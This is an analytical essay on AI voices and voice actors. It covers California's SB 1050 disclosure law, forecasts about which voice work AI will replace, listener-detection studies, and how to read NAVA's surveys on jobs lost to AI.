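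NAVA says it closed a loophole by lobbying to remove an exemption for audio-only advertisements. Legislative documents confirm that the exemption existed and was removed. Senator Angelique Ashby's original bill of February 2026 did not contain it. Ashby accepted it in April as part of a set of amendments to meet stakeholders' concerns, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1050 (Ashby)* (2026). The Senate passed the bill with the exemption, 38–0, on 28 May. On 11 June, Ashby amended the bill to cover audio advertisements again.

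It is less clear who persuaded Ashby. The Assembly committee's analysis of the June amendments doesn't name anyone who asked for the change, but it does mention that the amendments also brought the bill closer to another one on health advertising, which may be part of the explanation. NAVA is not on the lists of supporters in the April, May and June analyses. SAG-AFTRA sponsored the bill, and in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom signs new law to protect workers* (2026), the union's chief negotiator said it had helped to write the bill. NAVA had an obvious interest in the change and probably lobbied for it. It may well have spoken to Ashby's office without sending a formal letter, but no one else credits it with the result. The milder heading on NAVA's policy page, that it "helps get SB1050 signed into law", is easier to accept.

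The exemption mattered to advertisers too. New York's similar law, in force since June 2026, exempts audio advertisements, according to Huamani (2026) in *Ads in New York must now label AI-generated 'synthetic performers'*. In *FLOOR ALERT*, the technology trade association CCIA and its allies asked California to do the same. They argued that a spoken disclosure "consumes scarce airtime" on radio, podcasts and streaming audio, and that concern about synthetic performers is weakest there.

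The airtime argument has some merit, because a spoken disclosure is harder to fit alongside the rest of an advertisement than a caption is. One of the disclosures suggested in the bill, "no human performer is depicted", takes about two seconds to say, or roughly a fifteenth of a 30-second spot. That is a real but modest loss of airtime, and an advertiser can avoid it by hiring a person. The claim that audio matters least is harder to accept, since a radio listener can judge only by the voice.

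The law also raises a constitutional question. The advertising industry said it "places severe burdens on ordinary commercial speech", according to MediaPost's *Gov. Newsom Signs Law Requiring Disclosure Of AI-Generated Performers In Ads* (2026). American courts generally let a state require factual, uncontroversial disclosures that keep consumers from being deceived. In its analysis, the Senate Judiciary Committee thought the bill would probably pass this test, partly because synthetic performers can have a deceptive "visual flawlessness". That reason doesn't apply to radio advertisements. The committee's other reason, that some customers may care whether a company hires human actors, applies just as well to voices, and a court upholding the audio rule would probably have to rely on it.

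The final votes on 31 August were 66–7 in the Assembly and 40–0 in the Senate, according to LegiScan's *CA SB1050* (2026), and Newsom signed the bill on 16 September at SAG-AFTRA's headquarters. Public prosecutors can seek up to $2,500 per violation. The Assembly committee expected prosecutors to bring nearly all the cases, because a private plaintiff would have to show that the advertisement had cost them money. A voice actor who loses a radio campaign to an unlabelled synthetic voice will therefore usually have to persuade a prosecutor to bring a case.

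## Which voice work he expects AI to take

### Voice-over and voice acting

In his June 2026 interview with Fox, Friedlander distinguished voice-over, which delivers information, from voice acting, which conveys emotion. He expects AI to take some "very entry level" voice-over work, such as compliance training, onboarding videos and instructional content. Clients order a lot of this material and change it often. He thinks performances in animation, games and film will be much harder for AI to replace, and he predicts a "resurgence in the demand for human created art".

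The forecast is vague about timing. Friedlander expected the industry to be in flux for another year or two, so it is too early to say whether he was right. The forecast also groups low-paid work with unemotional work, but the two don't always overlap. Voicing a guard with three lines in a video game is a beginner's job, but it is acting, while an experienced narrator may charge a good deal for a corporate film with hardly any emotion in it. The guard's role is at more risk than the narrator's if AI takes the cheapest jobs first, but not if it starts with the least emotional ones.

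### The General Electric manuals

Early in his career, Friedlander spent six months reading aloud General Electric training manuals on repairing train diesel engines. He described the job to Reynolds in 2023 as months of wrench sizes and torque values. Such manuals need updating, and he suggested that the company could update them with an authorised synthetic version of his voice and pay him for the licence. In 2026 he listed instructional content among the work AI was likely to take.

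The two views are easy to reconcile for updates to existing recordings. If the company changes a torque setting that comes up in forty recordings, it could book Friedlander again, but he would have to match the sound of a session from years earlier. With a licensed clone, an employee could type in the new number and get audio that matches the rest of the manual. Friedlander would lose the session to AI but still earn a fee.

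Friedlander's 2023 idea works best for actors whose recordings are already in use. A company updating a manual wants his voice because the older recordings are in his voice. The idea works less well for a new manual, because the company can use a stock synthetic voice that copies nobody in particular and have no actor to pay. Once that is cheap enough, it can redo the old manual as well.

Some clients may also clone a voice without licensing it. *V.O.I.C.E (Voice, Ownership, Identity, Control, Expression)*, a 2026 study of harms from synthetic voices, includes a complaint from an actor who had worked on a well-known game. The actor, who was taking legal action, said the company had cloned their voice for "pick-ups", the extra lines that actors normally come back to record.

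Licensing pays some people. *A voiceover artist earns nearly $5K a month renting her voice* (Royle, 2026) describes an artist who receives that income from AI companies after one day of recording. But she made the news because her case is unusual, so she is a poor guide to what most actors could expect. Parham told Reynolds that he would license his voice for "a couple million or something like that", which she would need more than thirty years to earn at her current rate. Many offers are less generous than hers. According to *Voices of Concern* (BriefGlance, 2026), clients had asked nearly a third of the voice actors in NAVA's 2026 survey to license their voices for AI, often for a single fee. The article appeared on a minor news site and relayed a NAVA announcement.

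None of this does much for newcomers, who have no old recordings for a client to match. Friedlander told Fox that they will need better training, a professional home studio, a good understanding of online casting sites and the ability to explain why a client should hire a person instead of AI. This is sensible advice for an individual, but it leaves out how beginners will pay for the training and the studio. The diesel manuals gave Friedlander six months of paid practice. Without jobs like that, more beginners will have to support themselves some other way while they learn, as he did by teaching music. The trade would probably lose some talented people who can't afford to wait.

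### Audiobooks and minor characters

Audiobooks are a hard case for Friedlander's distinction because the narrator of a novel both describes what happens and plays every character. Literary fiction depends heavily on expression, so on his view it should be fairly safe. An experiment published in April 2026, *Who cares about artificial intelligence*, suggests otherwise. Audiobook listeners rated literary excerpts performed by AI voices or professional actors, and the ratings differed very little. Neither the presence of dialogue nor listeners' expectations about whether the narrator was human affected the comparison.

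Short excerpts may make AI voices seem better than they are, since a voice that is pleasant for a few minutes could become tiresome over ten hours. The study is still the strongest evidence against Friedlander's prediction, because it tested the kind of expressive reading that he thinks AI will struggle with.

Hill reports in *New audiobook survey* that more than 1,000 American listeners surveyed by Edison Research rated an AI version of a science fiction thriller, with a separate voice for each character, above human narration. About 61% could not tell the two apart. Spoken, a company that produces AI audiobooks, paid for the survey, and listeners may simply have liked hearing a full cast.

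TechSpot's *40,000 AI-narrated audiobooks flood Audible, dividing authors and listeners* reports that Audible already carries more than 40,000 AI-narrated titles, largely because of a free Amazon tool for self-published authors. Many of those authors probably could never have paid a narrator and would otherwise have had no audio edition, so the figure doesn't mean that human narrators lost 40,000 jobs.

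The evidence on plain informational speech is more favourable to actors than Friedlander's distinction suggests. *Human-Likeness and Conversational Preference Diverge for Synthesized Agent Speech in Customer-Service Calls* (Girard, D'Avirro and colleagues, 2026) compared actors' recordings of customer-service lines with synthetic versions of the same lines made with six commercial systems. The study's 199 listeners heard the two versions in pairs. They chose the synthetic version 19% of the time when asked which sounded more like a real person, and 36% of the time when asked which they would rather talk to. On the second question, the most popular system roughly tied with the actors, at 49%.

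So actors did better against AI in customer service than in literary fiction, the reverse of what Friedlander's distinction predicts. The two experiments are not directly comparable. Hearing the same line twice in a row probably makes small differences easier to notice, and Girard and colleagues gave the systems no information about the conversation and no directions on how to speak. Still, emotional content doesn't seem to reliably predict what AI does badly. Friedlander may be right that AI will take informational work first, but if so, the main reason is probably price, since a company with thousands of training slides can accept a slightly worse voice.

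Price also matters for minor game characters. Whiting (2025), in *'I can't be friends with the machine'*, wrote that generative AI had hit voice actors hard, particularly in games, where many work on short contracts and some companies are already short of money. Friedlander counts games among the work that is safe from AI, and he told Butera that players were pushing back against AI voices. That pushback probably protects leading roles best. Players who spend fifty hours with a hero may complain about a flat performance, but fewer will notice one from a shopkeeper with two lines. Small parts, like the "additional voices" among Friedlander's own credits, count as acting by his definition, but they are probably among the more vulnerable jobs in the trade.

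### Commercials and consumer distrust

Friedlander is optimistic partly because of how consumers react to AI voices. He told Fox that when they find out a voice is AI-generated, they distrust the voice, the brand and the product, and that people "are not buying this technology". Gilfry, who is more worried, agreed in the Butera interview that consumers dislike AI voices they can recognise, but warned that the technology was becoming too good for them to notice.

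Listening experiments mostly support Gilfry. Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025), in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, played real and cloned voices to 300 people, who identified the clones correctly 61% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. The listeners did better with longer clips, which is mildly encouraging for narrators.

Stock synthetic voices were easier to spot than voice clones when Lavan, Irvine and colleagues tested both in late 2024 for *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* (2025). In one experiment, listeners judged clones to be human 58% of the time and real speakers 62%, a difference small enough to be chance. In another, they judged stock voices to be human 41% of the time and real speakers 81%. But before the researchers mentioned AI, listeners had rated those same stock voices as slightly more trustworthy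 than the human ones, at 58 against 54 on a 100-point scale. Distrust of AI voices therefore seems to come from knowing, or believing, that a voice is AI.

Industry research on commercials supports the same conclusion. In *AI Voices in Audio Ads*, Nwankwoala and Scroope report a study for the advertising group WPP in which 55 people rated ads higher when they believed the voice was human. But the AI-voiced ads did just as well on purchase intent, and fewer than half the participants correctly identified generic AI voices. The sample was small, and WPP has a commercial interest in AI advertising. In another industry test, labeling a voice as AI made people trust the brand less even when the label was wrong, according to ContentGrip's *Studio Resonate reveals the real impact of AI voices in advertising*.

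Friedlander is probably right about the way many consumers react when they learn a voice is AI, but too hopeful about how often they find out. Disclosure laws such as SB 1050 could therefore matter a lot for commercial work, though it is less clear how strongly people will respond to a label they see or hear every day. MediaCat's *AI disclosure* reports that a meta-analysis found disclosing AI cut click-through rates on advertisements by 2.23 percentage points. *From AI labels to trust*, published in October 2026, found that labels made AI videos seem less authentic but had no direct effect on trust. Neither result is specifically about voices.

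Listeners can also distrust human actors. Müller and Choong (2026), in *Eroding Trust in Real Speech*, collected 35,532 judgments from 1,768 people who played an online game of spotting fake audio. Players recognised fakes 71% of the time, barely less than the 73% in a similar study from 2021, though they did worse on fakes from commercial systems. Accuracy on real recordings fell from 73% to 64%, so players mistook more than a third of real voices for fakes. They were listening for tricks, unlike someone half-hearing a radio advertisement. But if merely believing that a voice is AI makes people trust a brand less, a client could hire a human actor and still lose some of that trust.

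### Counting lost jobs

Friedlander has explained that job losses are hard to measure because clients who choose an AI voice never post an audition, so actors don't know the job existed. He told Butera that he had also heard from actors whose clients tried AI and came back, in some cases because getting the AI voice right took longer than hiring a person. He did not know whether this was a trend.

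NAVA's surveys are the main source of figures. The association's foundation collected 1,305 responses for *The State of Voiceover* (2025) between 5 and 21 February 2025, and 1,379 for *The State of Voiceover* (2026) between 22 January and 22 February. Both times it recruited respondents through social media posts, voice-over groups on Facebook and its own contact list. The share who reported losing work to AI rose from about 14% to 21%, or from roughly 180 people to 290 if everyone answered the question.

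NAVA's publicity has described this result inconsistently. In BriefGlance's version of the May 2026 announcement, 21% had lost work "in the past year", up from 14%. A June press release, NAVA's *Nearly 15 percent of Voice Actors Say They Have Lost Jobs* (2026), gives 21% as the share who have "knowingly lost work", with no time limit, and calls this a "six percent increase". The figure in its title is probably the 2025 result. If that result was slightly under 15%, one writer may have cut it to 14% and another rounded it up, which would explain why the rise is seven points in the first account and six in the second. In relative terms, the share rose by nearly half.

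The time limit, "in the past year", matters more. For *The State of Voiceover* (2024), NAVA asked, "Have you ever knowingly lost a job to a synthetic voice?" An actor who lost one job in 2023 would answer yes every year afterwards. If NAVA kept the same wording, 21% is the share who had ever knowingly lost a job, and the time limit is a mistake that makes actors seem to be losing jobs much faster than they were.

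A gap of six or seven points between two random samples of this size would be very unlikely to arise by chance, but these respondents chose to take part. Actors who are angry about AI may be more likely to answer, which would raise the figure, while actors who have already left the trade are less likely to see the survey, which would lower it. NAVA's contact list grew from about 3,000 to 4,000 between the two surveys, so the second may have reached a different mix of actors. The percentage counts actors rather than income, so losing one small job counts the same as losing a main client.

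Some actors who "knowingly" lost work to AI may also be wrong about the cause. NAVA lists several ways they found out, including a client telling them about the replacement, hearing their own synthetic voice somewhere, and work from a client stopping with little or no notice. The last could also be a budget cut. But the surveys miss the jobs that actors never heard about. They are decent evidence that some voice actors had lost work to AI by early 2026, and that more of them knew it than a year before, but they can't show what share of all voice actors this is.

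Independent data on voice work is thin. *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* (Chin, Kala and colleagues, 2026), a report by staff at OpenAI and the freelance marketplace Upwork, found that job posts for content writing fell more than twice as fast as posts overall between early 2023 and early 2025. Video and animation gained ground. Voice work was among neither the 15 categories that gained the most share in the year to mid-2026 nor the 15 that lost the most. This is only slightly reassuring, because a category with 0.15% of all posts could lose half of them and still not be among the 15 biggest losers.

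A monthly count of voice-over jobs on a large casting site would be more useful. An individual actor can't notice an audition that a client never posted, but the total would fall if thousands were missing.
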